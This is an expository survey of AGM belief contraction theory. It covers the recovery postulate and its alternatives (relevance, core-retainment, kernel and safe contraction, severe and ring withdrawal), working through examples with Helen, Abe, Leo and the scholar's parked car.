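The Harper identity, K÷p = K ∩ (K\*¬p), always gives the withdrawal that satisfies recovery. To prove this, let ÷ be any withdrawal, \* the revision it produces, and p a belief in K that is not a logical truth. Every belief in K÷p is in K, by inclusion, and also in K\*¬p, which is the result of adding ¬p to K÷p. So K÷p is a subset of K ∩ (K\*¬p), and no withdrawal that produces the same revisions can keep more than this intersection.

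Suppose that the withdrawal satisfies recovery, and let r be any sentence in both K and K\*¬p. By recovery, K÷p contains p→r. It also contains ¬p→r, because adding ¬p to it yields r. These two conditionals imply r, so r is in K÷p, and K÷p equals K ∩ (K\*¬p).

K ∩ (K\*¬p) belongs to the same class and satisfies recovery. The worlds where it is true are those of K together with those of K\*¬p. Adding ¬p leaves only the worlds of K\*¬p, which gives the same revision as before. Adding p leaves only the worlds of K, which restores every original belief.

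Schulte's *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?* shows that this connection needs very few assumptions. If an operation never adds beliefs and treats ¬¬p in the same way as p, then it comes from some revision by the Harper identity if and only if it satisfies a version of recovery. The operation does not have to satisfy success. Schulte notes that this could count in favour of both principles, since each has its own motivation, but that any objection to recovery is also an objection to the Harper identity.

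In the Cleopatra example, the Harper identity gives the wrong result because it ignores Helen's reasons for her beliefs. She believes p↔q at first because she thinks Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter. If she learned that Cleopatra had no children, she would still believe p↔q, but because she thought Cleopatra had neither. The identity keeps p↔q because it is in both belief sets, although neither reason applies while Helen is undecided.

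### When recovery matters

If an agent gives up p only to add ¬p, it makes no difference whether the contraction satisfies recovery. Anyone who wants only a theory of revision can therefore accept recovery for convenience. *On Iterated Contraction* (2017) points out that AGM revisions and contractions correspond one to one when recovery holds. If recovery is dropped, many different withdrawals can produce the same revision.

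Recovery matters when contraction is an end in itself, because the agent then remains undecided about p and may later learn something compatible with it. Repealing a law is a contraction of this kind, since a legislature that repeals a ban does not enact the opposite rule. AGM theory began with the study of such repeals.

Whether recovery is reasonable in such cases depends on why the agent gave up p. Schulte mentions a scientist who accepts a theory but suspends belief in it to consider alternatives. She has not lost her evidence for the theory or for anything she inferred from it, so if she decides the theory was right after all, she should return to all her original beliefs. Helen did lose her evidence, and learning that Cleopatra had a child does not restore it.

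Giving up recovery would not solve every problem of this kind. Chopra and colleagues report that John Cantwell constructed examples for repeated revision that resemble the Cleopatra and George examples. Suppose that Helen first comes to believe that Cleopatra had no children, and then that Cleopatra had a child. If Helen still ranks w1 as the most plausible of the four worlds, she will move from w4 back to w1 and again believe that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter. To avoid this, Helen has to change how she ranks the worlds when she learns that the book is a novel.

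## The relevance postulate and belief bases

A theory of contraction without recovery needs another postulate to stop agents from giving up far more beliefs than they need to. Hansson proposed two candidates, relevance and core-retainment. Fermé and colleagues explain that both concern what justifies removing each lost belief.

Suppose an agent gives up p and also loses another belief, r.

- *Relevance* requires a set K′ such that K÷p ⊆ K′ ⊆ K, K′ does not imply p, and K′ ∪ {r} implies p.
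- *Core-retainment* requires a set K′ such that K′ ⊆ K, K′ does not imply p, and K′ ∪ {r} implies p.

Relevance and core-retainment both allow the agent to give up r only if some set of its original beliefs doesn't imply p but does once r is added. Relevance also requires this set to include every belief the agent has kept, so any contraction that satisfies relevance satisfies core-retainment. Core-retainment allows the agent to give up r even if r helped to imply p only together with beliefs the agent has also given up.

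### How core-retainment brings back recovery

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces core-retainment as an attempt at a less controversial substitute for recovery, and notes that it seems weaker than recovery. However, core-retainment implies recovery on belief sets.

To prove this, let r be any belief in K, and suppose that the agent loses p→r when it gives up p. By core-retainment, some subset K′ of K does not imply p, but K′ and p→r together do. Then K′ implies (p→r)→p, and by Peirce's law K′ implies p, a contradiction. So the agent keeps p→r and regains r when it adds p again.

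The postulate is a weak safeguard because a belief set contains so many sentences. If p is in K, then so is r→p for any r. Since r and r→p together imply p, r helps to imply p unless r→p implies p by itself, which happens only when r follows from ¬p. Core-retainment therefore protects only the beliefs that follow from ¬p, which are the beliefs that survive full meet contraction. Carol can lose her belief that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* when she gives up her belief about the subsidy, because she also believes "if Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*, the party backs the subsidy". Helen, who read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, must keep p↔q when she gives up p∨q, because p↔q follows from ¬(p∨q).

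On belief sets, relevance follows from the six basic postulates. An operation that satisfies them is a partial meet contraction, so if contracting K by p removes r, some selected remainder lacks r. That remainder includes K÷p and does not imply p, but adding r would make it imply p, so it can serve as the K′ that relevance requires. Given the other five postulates, recovery, relevance and core-retainment are therefore equivalent on belief sets.

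Fermé and colleagues also list a condition called disjunctive elimination, under which an agent may lose r only if it also loses p∨r. Recovery follows even more directly from this condition. The disjunction of p and p→r is a logical truth, which no agent can lose, so the agent must keep p→r.

### Helen's basic beliefs

Contraction works differently on a belief base, which need not contain the consequences of its members. The definitions of remainders and selection functions stay the same, except that remainders are subsets of the base A. A belief that follows from the base but is not in it is held only as long as the base implies it.

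Suppose Helen's base is {p, q}, where p is "Cleopatra had a son" and q is "Cleopatra had a daughter". To give up p∨q, she must also give up p and q, because each implies p∨q. The only remainder is therefore the empty set. When she later learns that Cleopatra had a child, her base becomes {p∨q}, and she has no opinion about whether the child was a boy or a girl, which is an outcome that recovery rules out.

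Suppose an agent with the belief base {p, q} contracts it by p∨q. She must give up both p and q, which leaves the empty set. This satisfies relevance because the empty set does not imply p∨q, but adding either p or q to it would. She also loses p↔q, which followed from her base. Relevance would have required her to keep p↔q in a belief set, but the postulate does not apply to it here because it was not in the base.

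The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the coin example the same way. If "someone tossed the coin" and "it landed heads" are both basic beliefs, the agent loses both when it gives up the first, and adding the first back does not restore the second.

Original beliefs return when they should. The man with the latchkey regains his belief that he can get in if "if I have my key, I can get in" is one of his basic beliefs. Suppose Helen had also read in a reliable chronicle that Cleopatra either had no children or had twins, a boy and a girl. Then p↔q would be a basic belief too. She would keep it after learning that the other book was a novel, and would be right to conclude from "Cleopatra had a child" that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter.

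A base therefore records, at least roughly, the information about reasons that Makinson found missing from belief sets.

A contraction on a base A determines one on the belief set K = Cn(A), by the rule K÷p = Cn(A÷p). If the base is finite and its contraction is partial meet, the contraction on K satisfies every basic postulate except, possibly, recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three further postulates that complete the characterization. One of them, conservativity, resembles relevance. It requires that if some belief survives giving up q but not giving up p, then there is some sentence r such that K÷r includes K÷p and does not imply p, but K÷r and K÷q together imply p.

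### Four postulates are enough

On a base, relevance does the work that recovery does on belief sets:

*An operation on a set A is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies success, inclusion, relevance and uniformity.*

Uniformity requires A÷p = A÷q whenever each subset of A implies p if and only if it implies q. It replaces extensionality because two sentences can have the same remainders in a base without being equivalent, as the bus and ferry times do in the timetable example. Garapa and Reis prove that weakening uniformity to extensionality gives four postulates that characterize contractions in which the selection can depend on the sentence being contracted, not only on its remainders, but is the same for equivalent sentences.

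Vacuity is missing from the list because it follows from relevance and inclusion. If A does not imply p, then adding a member of A to a subset of A cannot make that subset imply p, so the agent loses nothing. The agent also loses nothing if p is a logical truth, because every K′ already implies p. Closure makes no sense for a base, but relevance provides a substitute called relative closure, which says that the agent keeps any basic belief that follows from what it has kept. Adding such a belief to a set that includes A÷p does not change what the set implies, so it cannot bring back p.

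To prove the theorem, suppose first that the operation is a partial meet contraction. Success and inclusion hold as before, and uniformity holds because sentences implied by the same subsets have the same remainders. If the agent loses r, some selected remainder lacks r, and this remainder is the set relevance requires.

For the other direction, let γ select every remainder that includes A÷p, as in the proof for belief sets. Uniformity ensures that γ gives one answer for each set of remainders. If the contraction removes r, then by relevance some subset A′ of A includes A÷p and does not imply p, but implies p once r is added. By the upper bound property, some remainder X includes A′. X cannot contain r, or it would imply p, so r is not in the intersection of the selected remainders. The intersection is therefore A÷p.

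This proof is shorter than the one from recovery, which first requires constructing a set like A′ from conditionals. It also uses no connectives, so the theorem can hold in logics that lack them.

### Cutting kernels

Hansson's kernel contraction starts from the p-kernels of a belief base A, which are the minimal subsets of A that imply p, whereas remainders are the maximal subsets that do not. To give up p, the agent has to remove at least one sentence from every p-kernel. An incision function σ selects the sentences to remove, all of which must belong to some p-kernel, and the agent keeps the rest of A.

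Suppose Leo believes that his neighbour Ann is at home (a), on the basis of three basic beliefs:

- Her car is in the drive (c).
- Her bicycle is in the drive (b).
- If either is in the drive, she is at home, or (b∨c)→a, which we can call the rule.

There are two a-kernels, one containing the rule and c, and the other containing the rule and b. Leo can break both in five ways.

| What Leo removes | What Leo keeps | Can partial meet contraction give this result? |
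|---|---|---|
| The rule | b and c | Yes |
| b and c | The rule | Yes |
| All three | Nothing | Yes |
| The rule and c | b | No |
| The rule and b | c | No |

In the fourth row, Leo gives up both c, the belief that Ann's car is in the drive, and the rule. Giving up c satisfies core-retainment, because c and the rule together imply a. It violates relevance, because any set of his original beliefs that contains b and does not imply a would still not imply a if c were added. Leo removed c to break one kernel and the rule to break the other, without noticing that removing the rule breaks both.

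Core-retainment is exactly the condition that allows this. A sentence r helps some subset of A to imply p if and only if r belongs to a p-kernel. If A′ does not imply p but A′ ∪ {r} does, then by compactness A′ ∪ {r} has a minimal subset that implies p, and that subset must contain r. Conversely, removing r from a p-kernel leaves a set that does not imply p until r is restored. Core-retainment therefore allows the agent to remove only members of p-kernels, while success requires it to remove at least one member of each. Hansson proved that kernel contractions are the operations that satisfy success, inclusion, uniformity and core-retainment.

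Kernel contraction can also remove a sentence that still follows from what the agent keeps. A smooth incision function prevents this because, whenever it removes a sentence, it also removes at least one element from every subset of A that implies that sentence. Garapa and Reis collect the resulting theorems.

| Operation | Postulates on a base | Postulates on a belief set |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel contraction | Success, inclusion, uniformity, core-retainment | The same four |
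| Smooth kernel contraction | Those four and relative closure | The six basic AGM postulates |
| Partial meet contraction | Success, inclusion, uniformity, relevance | The six basic AGM postulates |

Leo's contraction in the fourth row is smooth, so even a smooth contraction on a base can satisfy core-retainment but not relevance. On a belief set, smoothness removes the difference between the two postulates, because core-retainment yields recovery and smoothness provides closure.

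### Safe contraction

Alchourrón and Makinson had already used minimal sets of beliefs that imply p, called p-kernels, before Hansson defined kernel contraction. In their safe contraction, the agent ranks its beliefs, removes the lowest-ranked members of each p-kernel, and then restores any original belief that follows from those that remain. The ranking must contain no cycles and treat equivalent sentences alike.

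Abe's entrenchment ordering can serve as the ranking. It puts p, p∧q, p↔q and q→p at level 1, q and p→q at level 2, and p∨q at level 3. His belief set has six q-kernels, counting equivalent sentences once.

| q-kernel | What Abe removes |
|---|---|
| q | q |
| p∧q | p∧q |
| p and p→q | p |
| p and p↔q | both |
| p∨q and p→q | p→q |
| p∨q and p↔q | p↔q |

He is left with p∨q, q→p and the logical truths. Since p∨q and q→p together imply p, he restores p and ends up with Cn(p), as he did under the entrenchment rule. This also explains how Abe can give up p→q and keep the less entrenched p. He first removes p because it is the less entrenched member of one kernel, then restores it because the beliefs he kept imply it.

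On belief sets, safe contraction satisfies all eight AGM postulates if the ranking meets two conditions, and every operation that satisfies them comes from such a ranking. The first condition is that if b ranks above a, then everything b implies ranks above a, and b ranks above everything that implies a. The second is that if b ranks above a, then any third sentence ranks above a or below b. Eve's strict preferences violate the second condition, because p∨q ranks above p on both of her standards, but q neither ranks above p on both nor ranks below p∨q on both.

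Safe contraction on a base is less satisfactory. Suppose Leo ranks c lowest, then the rule, and b highest. He removes c from one kernel and the rule from the other, and neither follows from b, so he loses c needlessly. Nebel's method for ranked bases avoids this by adding beliefs in order, starting with the highest-ranked. Leo would keep b, reject the rule because b and the rule together imply a, and then keep c because b and c do not.

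### Logics that cannot express the missing sentence

The proof that core-retainment yields recovery relies on a conditional that obeys Peirce's law, and not every useful logic has one. Description logics, which computer scientists use to write ontologies (formal catalogues of concepts and their relations), often lack some of the classical connectives. Horn logic also lacks some, since it allows only conjunctions of clauses that each contain at most one unnegated basic sentence. These restrictions make reasoning faster.

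Horn logic allows the sentence q→p, because it is equivalent to ¬q∨p, but does not allow p∨q. Consider an agent who believes p and its Horn consequences, in a language with only the basic sentences p and q. Counting equivalent sentences once, it has three beliefs, namely p, q→p and the logical truths. If it gives up q→p, it must also give up p, and only the logical truths remain. Adding q→p again does not bring back p, so recovery fails. Tennant mistakenly offered the same counterexample against recovery for classical belief sets, where the agent could keep p∨q and derive p from it once q→p is added again.

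Relevance still holds here, because adding p to the logical truths would bring back q→p. So the agent can satisfy relevance but not the other postulate.

*On AGM for Non-Classical Logics* (Wassermann, 2010) reports a result by Giorgos Flouris that a logic allows contractions satisfying all six basic postulates exactly when it is decomposable. A logic is decomposable if, whenever B is weaker than A but implies more than the logical truths, there is also a C weaker than A such that B and C together are equivalent to A. An agent that believes A and gives up B could then keep C, which would restore A if B were added back. Horn logic is not decomposable, since nothing weaker than p combines with q→p to give p.

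Many ontology languages fail it too, so Ribeiro, Wassermann and colleagues studied relevance as a replacement in *Belief Contraction in Web-Ontology Languages*. *Minimal change* (2013), also by Ribeiro, Wassermann and colleagues, extended the comparison to all monotonic logics, those in which adding premises never removes a conclusion, and concluded that relevance is in practice the more widely applicable standard.

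Wassermann states a stronger result, that contractions with relevance in place of recovery exist in every logic whose consequence operation has the three basic properties of Cn. This is false without a further assumption, such as compactness. Suppose a logic without connectives has sentences a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, each of which implies the ones before it. Suppose also that p follows from any infinite set of these sentences but from no finite set, and that p implies everything. An agent who believes all these sentences and gives up p can keep only finitely many of the others. It could always have kept the next one as well, so the contraction violates relevance. The contraction trivially satisfies recovery, because adding p back restores every belief. Wassermann's theorem for bases assumes only compactness and monotony.

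Recovery can hold even without compactness in a logic that has the classical connectives. *Effective AGM Belief Contraction* (2024) describes exhaustive contraction functions, which Ribeiro, Nayak and Wassermann introduced for such logics. The agent selects complete consistent theories that lack p, rather than remainders, and keeps the original beliefs that belong to all of them. A complete theory that lacks p contains ¬p, and therefore every conditional p→r, so recovery follows.

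### Entrenchment without disjunctions

Horn logic also complicates entrenchment-based contraction, because the contraction rule compares p with p∨q, which may not be a Horn sentence. Zhuang and Pagnucco (2014), in *Entrenchment-Based Horn Contraction*, replace the disjunction with the weakest Horn sentences that imply it. An agent who gives up p keeps q if at least one of these Horn sentences is more entrenched than p.

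Suppose Abe had to use this rule. The weakest Horn sentences that imply p∨q are p and q. Neither is more entrenched than q, so he loses p when he gives up q. In classical logic he kept p because he could rank p∨q above both p and q.

Zhuang and Pagnucco prove that their contraction satisfies Horn versions of all eight AGM postulates except recovery, and an extra postulate that reflects the limits of the language. *A Generalisation of AGM Contraction and Revision to Fragments of First-Order Logic*, by Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, extends the method to any fragment of first-order logic that has conjunction, including most description logics. Recovery is again the only AGM postulate they have to give up.

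Some non-classical logics do not have this effect. In a paraconsistent logic, an agent can believe both p and ¬p without being committed to every sentence. Coniglio, Figallo and Testa (2024), in *Paraconsistent Belief Revision*, study paraconsistent logics with an extra operator for marking a sentence as consistent. In their system, recovery and relevance again imply each other, because these logics weaken negation but leave the conditional unchanged. One of their axioms is (p→r)∨p, which yields Peirce's law because, if (p→r)→p is true, p follows from either disjunct. The argument from core-retainment to recovery does not use negation, so it still works.

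Coniglio and colleagues also define an extension of their basic logic in which equivalent sentences are interchangeable everywhere. Most earlier logics of this family lacked that property, so no one had been able to define epistemic entrenchment for them.

### Beliefs with no vocabulary in common

The name "relevance" seems too strong for Hansson's postulate, which allows Carol to lose a belief about *Hamlet* because of a doubt about a subsidy. In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed a criterion that uses the basic sentences beliefs share and would forbid this.

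Parikh's criterion depends on how finely we can divide an agent's beliefs into separate topics. A splitting of K sorts its basic sentences into groups so that K is equivalent to a union of sets that each use basic sentences from only one group. If K is Cn({p, q}), we can put p and q in separate groups, because {p} and {q} together are equivalent to K. If K is Cn(p∨q), they must stay in one group. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) shows that the non-empty overlaps between the groups of any two splittings also form a splitting. Any two splittings therefore have a common refinement, so every finite set of sentences has a unique finest splitting. Kourousias and Makinson (2007) proved the same for infinite sets in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change*.

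We call r relevant to p if, after we remove any redundant basic sentences from both, they share a basic sentence or some group in the finest splitting contains a basic sentence from each. Parikh's condition requires an agent who gives up p to keep every belief irrelevant to p.

Bob violates Parikh's condition because he keeps p↔q and loses q when he gives up p. His contraction satisfies Hansson's postulate, since p↔q does not imply p by itself but does together with q. But p and q belong to different groups, so under Parikh's condition q is irrelevant to p and Bob should have kept it. Makinson and Kourousias (2006) use a contraction of exactly this form in *Respecting relevance in belief change* to show that AGM contraction can violate the condition. Carol, who keeps only p→q, also violates it, and only Abe satisfies it.

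### Contracting the finest splitting

Kourousias and Makinson repair this by contracting a base instead of K itself. The agent replaces K with an equivalent set of sentences sorted by the finest splitting, then applies any partial meet contraction to that set. In the example, K becomes {p, q}. The only remainder by p is {q}, so Bob keeps q whatever his selection function.

To see why this always works, assume that K is consistent, and let G be a group that is irrelevant to p. Take any set of the sorted beliefs that does not imply p. There is a world where all the beliefs in the set are true and p is false. In that world, we can change the truth values of the basic sentences in G so that all the beliefs about G become true. This doesn't affect p or the beliefs about other groups, so the set still does not imply p after we add all the beliefs about G. Every remainder by p therefore contains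 all the beliefs about G, and no selection function can remove them.

The repair also gives the right answer for Helen, since it turns her belief set into the base {p, q}. Parikh's condition does not contribute to this result, since p∨q shares vocabulary with both p and q and the condition therefore protects neither. The improvement comes from contracting a base, but this also makes recovery fail.

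### Whose vocabulary?

Makinson and Kourousias do not think that agents should always respect Parikh's condition. Doing so treats only basic sentences as epistemically significant, a policy they find hard to justify in theory, though it can be convenient for computation. For example, suppose Bob expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy only because her party backs it and she follows her party. If he stops believing that the party backs it, he has no reason left to believe that she will vote for it, but respecting the condition forces him to keep that belief.

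The condition also has a strange consequence, given how Bob came to his beliefs. Before he learned the party's position, he believed only p↔q, so p and q were in the same group and relevant to each other. Once he learned p and inferred q, the finest splitting separated them, and q became irrelevant to p even though he had used p to infer it. Makinson (2009), in *Propositional Relevance through Letter-Sharing*, notes more generally that strengthening a belief set can make relevant sentences irrelevant.

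Makinson also found that the verdicts depend on the choice of language, which is a deeper problem. Suppose we replace the basic sentence q with v, "Ms Smith's vote matches her party's position", which is true exactly when p↔q is. We can still express everything we could before, since q is equivalent to p↔v. In the new language, Bob's beliefs are Cn({p, v}), and the finest splitting separates p from v. An agent who gives up p must now keep v, which is what Bob does. Abe keeps p↔v and loses v, so this time Abe violates the condition. Both agents have the same beliefs as before and consider the same worlds possible.

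Makinson responds by letting the agent declare that certain basic sentences are connected, and using the finest splitting that keeps connected sentences in the same group. Contraction based on this splitting respects a correspondingly weaker notion of relevance. If Bob declares that p and q are connected, there is only one group, and he can represent his beliefs as {p, p↔q}. He can then give up p, keep p↔q and lose q, as he did originally. This removes the objection, but Bob has to supply the connection himself, because it depends on why he believes q, and K doesn't include his reasons.

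## Contraction without recovery

An agent with a belief base can violate recovery for good reasons, but those reasons depend on information in the base that a belief set lacks. Several theorists have tried to do without recovery using only the usual AGM belief set and ordering, changing only how the agent uses the ordering.

The best-known of these operations is severe withdrawal. Under Gärdenfors and Makinson's rule, an agent who gives up p keeps a belief q if p < p∨q. Severe withdrawal compares p with q directly:

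*If p is not a logical truth, a belief q in K survives the removal of p if and only if p < q.*

Under one rule, the agent keeps exactly those beliefs that are more entrenched than the one it gives up. Rott introduced this rule in 1991 as a quick way to calculate revisions, and remarked that it gives up too many sentences. Six years later, Rott and Pagnucco recommended it as a method of contraction in its own right.

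Abe's ordering has p∨q at level 3, q and p→q at level 2, and his other beliefs, apart from the logical truths, at level 1. The two rules give these results:

| Belief Abe gives up | AGM contraction | Severe withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| p, p∧q, p↔q or q→p | Cn(q) | Cn(q) |
| q or p→q | Cn(p) | Cn(p∨q) |
| p∨q | Cn(p↔q) | Cn(∅) |

When Abe gives up q by severe withdrawal, he also loses p, his belief that the party backs the subsidy, because p is less entrenched than q. If he then adds q again, he ends up with Cn(q). The belief he kept, p∨q, already follows from q, so it does not help restore p, and he is left with no opinion on whether p is true.

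In terms of spheres, an AGM agent adds only the nearest worlds where the abandoned sentence is false. Severe withdrawal adds every world in the smallest sphere that contains such a world. The nearest world where q is false is w2, at distance 2, so Abe adds w2 and also w3, which is at distance 1.

### Economy, indifference and preference

Rott and Pagnucco argue for severe withdrawal from three principles:

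- *Economy*: keep loss to a minimum.
- *Indifference*: treat things equally if you hold them in equal regard.
- *Strict preference*: treat a thing more favourably if you hold it in higher regard.

Rott and Pagnucco point out that AGM agents already compromise on economy when they keep only what equally good remainders have in common, as indifference requires. However, AGM applies indifference and preference only to worlds where the abandoned sentence is false. When Abe gives up q, he comes to consider w2 possible but still rules out w3, although he finds w3 more plausible than w2.

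Rott and Pagnucco see no justification for this restriction. If we apply the principles to all worlds, an agent who admits one world must also admit every world that is at least as plausible. Economy then requires only that the agent stop at the first sphere containing a world where the abandoned sentence is false. The agent admits that whole sphere, and the resulting operation is severe withdrawal.

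The same argument works for sentences. We saw that AGM contraction by q lets Abe keep p and lose p→q, although p→q is more entrenched. Under severe withdrawal, an agent never loses a belief while keeping a less entrenched one.

This argument depends on Rott and Pagnucco's questionable assumption that the agent has no reason to change its ordering when it comes to doubt q. The argument is appealing if the ordering measures plausibility, since it seems odd for Abe to take w2 seriously and dismiss something he finds more likely. But suppose Abe hears that Ms Smith may be too ill to vote. This makes w2 more plausible than it was and has no bearing on w3, where she votes and her party does not back the subsidy. AGM contraction treats a doubt about q as a reason to take seriously only worlds where q is false, and Abe has such a reason here.

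### Levi's route to the same operation

Levi arrived at severe withdrawal by trying to minimize the loss of informational value. According to Rott and Pagnucco, he started with a wider set of options than the remainders. Like a remainder of K by p, each of Levi's saturatable contractions adds one world where p is false, but it may also add any number of worlds where p is true.

Levi then tried three measures of value. The first, based on probability, never allowed an agent to suspend judgment between equally good options. The second was an early version of damped informational value, which he gave up partly because it matched the first in some cases but not others. The third leads to severe withdrawal.

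When Grace gives up q, her best options are Cn(p) and Cn(p∨q), which have the same damped value. Under Levi's rule for ties, an agent with several optimal options adopts their intersection if that is also optimal. Grace therefore keeps only Cn(p∨q), as Abe does under severe withdrawal. In general, once an agent has admitted the nearest world where the abandoned sentence is false, it can add any nearer world without losing damped value, so under the rule for ties it adds them all.

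Levi calls the operation mild contraction and objects to the word "severe", because the agent loses as little value as possible. Rott and Pagnucco reply that "severe" refers to how many beliefs the agent loses, and that their argument does not depend on the name. Levi's argument is only as good as his measure of value, though, and that measure does not count the loss of Grace's belief that the party backs the subsidy.

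### Why recovery has to go

Severe withdrawal satisfies closure, inclusion, vacuity and success, and it leaves K unchanged when the abandoned sentence is a logical truth. One further postulate completes the characterization:

*Strong inclusion*: if p is not in K÷q, then K÷q ⊆ K÷p.

If the agent loses p in giving up q, then every belief that remains after giving up q also remains after giving up p. Fermé and colleagues note that extensionality follows from these conditions. So does linearity, the property that one of any two results includes the other. Abe's three results, for example, are Cn(q), Cn(p∨q) and Cn(∅), and each includes the next.

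Rott and Pagnucco prove that no operation can satisfy strong inclusion and all eight AGM postulates, unless each belief in K either is a logical truth or implies everything else in K. Let p be a belief that does neither, and suppose that some r that is not a logical truth survives the removal of p. By linearity, K÷r ⊆ K÷p, since the opposite inclusion would put r in K÷r. By recovery, K÷r contains r→p, so K÷p contains both r→p and r, and therefore p, which violates success. So only logical truths can survive the removal of p. Adding p again then gives Cn(p), which is smaller than K, so recovery fails.

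Severe withdrawal produces the same revisions as the AGM contraction based on the same ordering, because adding ¬p eliminates the extra worlds that severe withdrawal admits. Rott proved this using sentences instead of worlds. If AGM contraction by p keeps q, then p < p∨q, so severe withdrawal keeps p∨q, which implies q once the agent adds ¬p. An agent can therefore revise by ¬p by keeping every belief more entrenched than p, adding ¬p, and closing the result under consequence, without working out how entrenched p∨q is.

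Severe withdrawal also translates directly into AGM contraction, since a belief q survives severe withdrawal of p exactly when it survives AGM contraction by p∧q. In other words, an agent withdrawing p keeps q exactly when it would keep q if it had to give up at least one of p and q.

An even more drastic operation, which Rott and Pagnucco call iron-fisted withdrawal, also yields the same revisions. It keeps only the beliefs that survive AGM contraction by p and follow from p. If Abe gave up p in this way, he would be left with Cn(p∨q) and would lose q, although q is more entrenched than p. Rott and Pagnucco reject this operation, asking why an agent should keep only consequences of the belief it wants to retract.

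### The parked car and *The Tempest*

The main objection to severe withdrawal is a property called expulsiveness:

*If neither p nor q is a logical truth, then p is not in K÷q or q is not in K÷p.*

Under the rule, q survives the removal of p only if p < q, and p survives the removal of q only if q < p. These conditions cannot both hold. If the two beliefs are equally entrenched, neither condition holds, so giving up either belief removes the other.

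The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but expulsiveness does not allow this. Suppose she is less sure about her car than about Shakespeare. If she comes to doubt that he wrote the play, she must also stop believing that her car is in front of the house.

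Even more strangely, whether she regains her belief about the car can depend on what she later learns about Shakespeare. If "the car is there or Shakespeare wrote it" is more entrenched than either belief, as we would expect for unrelated matters, this disjunction survives when she gives up her belief about Shakespeare. If she then learns that he did not write the play, the disjunction implies that the car is there, and she regains that belief. If she learns that he did write it, the disjunction implies nothing about the car, and she remains undecided.

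Rott and Pagnucco agree that expulsiveness is undesirable and call it "the bitter pill we have to swallow" for following indifference and preference. Recovery matters when the agent remains undecided, so it would not help to reply that the lost belief returns whenever the agent completes a revision.

A better defence is that severe withdrawal suits a different kind of doubt, where the agent in effect raises its standard for belief until p no longer meets it. The scholar might do this if someone convinced her that she was overconfident in general, or if she wanted to argue with a sceptic using only premises she considered safer than p. It would be reasonable for her to lose her belief about the car in those cases, but not when she has learned only that a scholar of Elizabethan drama disputes who wrote the play.

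Using a belief base does not by itself prevent such losses. Mary-Anne Williams defined brutal contraction, a counterpart of severe withdrawal for ranked bases. The agent goes down the ranking, keeping each class of sentences, and stops before the first class that would bring back the sentence it is giving up. Suppose Leo believes that Ann is at home. He ranks "her bicycle is in the drive" highest, then the rule connecting vehicles with her being at home, and then "her car is in the drive". To stop believing that she is at home, he keeps the belief about the bicycle and rejects the rule. He also loses the belief about the car, because it ranks below the rule. Under Nebel's method he would have continued past the rule and kept the belief about the car. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2016), in *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal*, show that, for a finite base, the consequences of the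 sentences kept by brutal contraction are exactly what a severe withdrawal would leave, if the entrenchment ordering is derived from the ranked base by Williams's method.

### Between the two operations

Lindström and Rabinowicz proposed that any reasonable contraction should keep at least as much as severe withdrawal and no more than AGM contraction, without recommending either one. Their proposal is now known as the interpolation thesis. When Abe gives up q, for example, the limits are Cn(p∨q) and Cn(p). No belief set lies strictly between them in his small language, so he has to choose one or the other. In larger languages there can be many options, and the thesis does not determine which is best.

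Fermé's *On the Logic of Theory Change: Contraction without Recovery* (1998) proposes an operation called semi-contraction. To give up p, the agent picks a belief r that AGM contraction by p would remove, and keeps only what survives both AGM contraction by p and AGM contraction by p→r. Adding p again would bring r back only if p→r had been kept, so recovery fails whenever this conditional is not a logical truth. The idea comes from a condition that André Fuhrmann proposed for belief bases, under which an agent who retracts a belief should also lose whatever it believed "just because" of that belief.

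Fermé designed semi-contraction for cases like Helen's, where p is "Cleopatra had a son" and q is "Cleopatra had a daughter". If she picks p∧q as r when she gives up p∨q, the conditional (p∨q)→(p∧q) is equivalent to p↔q, the belief that caused the trouble. If she finds "only a son" and "only a daughter" equally plausible, contraction by p↔q adds both worlds, so she keeps only logical truths. When she then learns that Cleopatra had a child, she has no opinion about its sex, as she should.

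However, the ordering does not determine which r an agent should pick, and a poor choice can remove too much. Suppose Abe gives up p and picks p∧q as r. The conditional is then equivalent to p→q, and contraction by it leaves Cn(p). Contraction by p leaves Cn(q), so Abe keeps only the intersection, Cn(p∨q), and loses q, which even severe withdrawal of p would have kept. Semi-contraction therefore stays within Lindström and Rabinowicz's limits only if we exclude such choices, and Rott and Pagnucco's comparison covers only semi-contractions they consider reasonable.

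### Ring withdrawal

Ring withdrawal needs no such choice. Nayak suggested it to Rott and Pagnucco in the 1990s, and Fermé and colleagues developed the theory in 2024. The agent finds the nearest worlds where p is false and adds every world at the same distance, whether or not p is true there, but doesn't add any nearer worlds. The result always lies between those of severe withdrawal and AGM contraction.

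Fermé and colleagues replace recovery with a weaker postulate:

*Recuperation*: if K÷q implies p, then K ⊆ Cn((K÷p) ∪ (K÷q)).

If p survives the removal of q, then adding the beliefs in K÷q to K÷p restores everything the agent lost by giving up p. This follows from recovery and closure, because K÷q contains p, and adding p to K÷p is enough to restore K.

Ring withdrawal satisfies recuperation. If neither p nor q is a logical truth and p survives the removal of q, then p is true in every world the agent added to give up q. The agent must have added worlds at a different distance to give up p, so the two sets of added worlds do not overlap. Only the worlds in [K] satisfy both results, so together the results imply everything in K.

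Their other new postulate, strong conjunctive inclusion, requires that if p is not in K÷(p∧q), then K÷(p∧q) = K÷p. Fermé and colleagues prove that the ring withdrawals are exactly the operations that satisfy these two postulates together with closure, inclusion, vacuity, success and extensionality. These operations also satisfy both of Gärdenfors's supplementary postulates, so recovery is the only AGM postulate they need not satisfy.

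Ring withdrawal is not expulsive in general. Abe's worlds are all at different distances, so he keeps q when he gives up p and keeps p when he gives up q. But the problem returns when worlds tie. Suppose the scholar is equally sure about her car and *The Tempest*. Then the nearest world where the car is gone is as close as the nearest world where someone else wrote the play. If she gives up either belief, she adds both worlds and loses the other belief too. She can give up one without losing the other only if she ranks one above the other, and she has least reason to rank beliefs that are unrelated.

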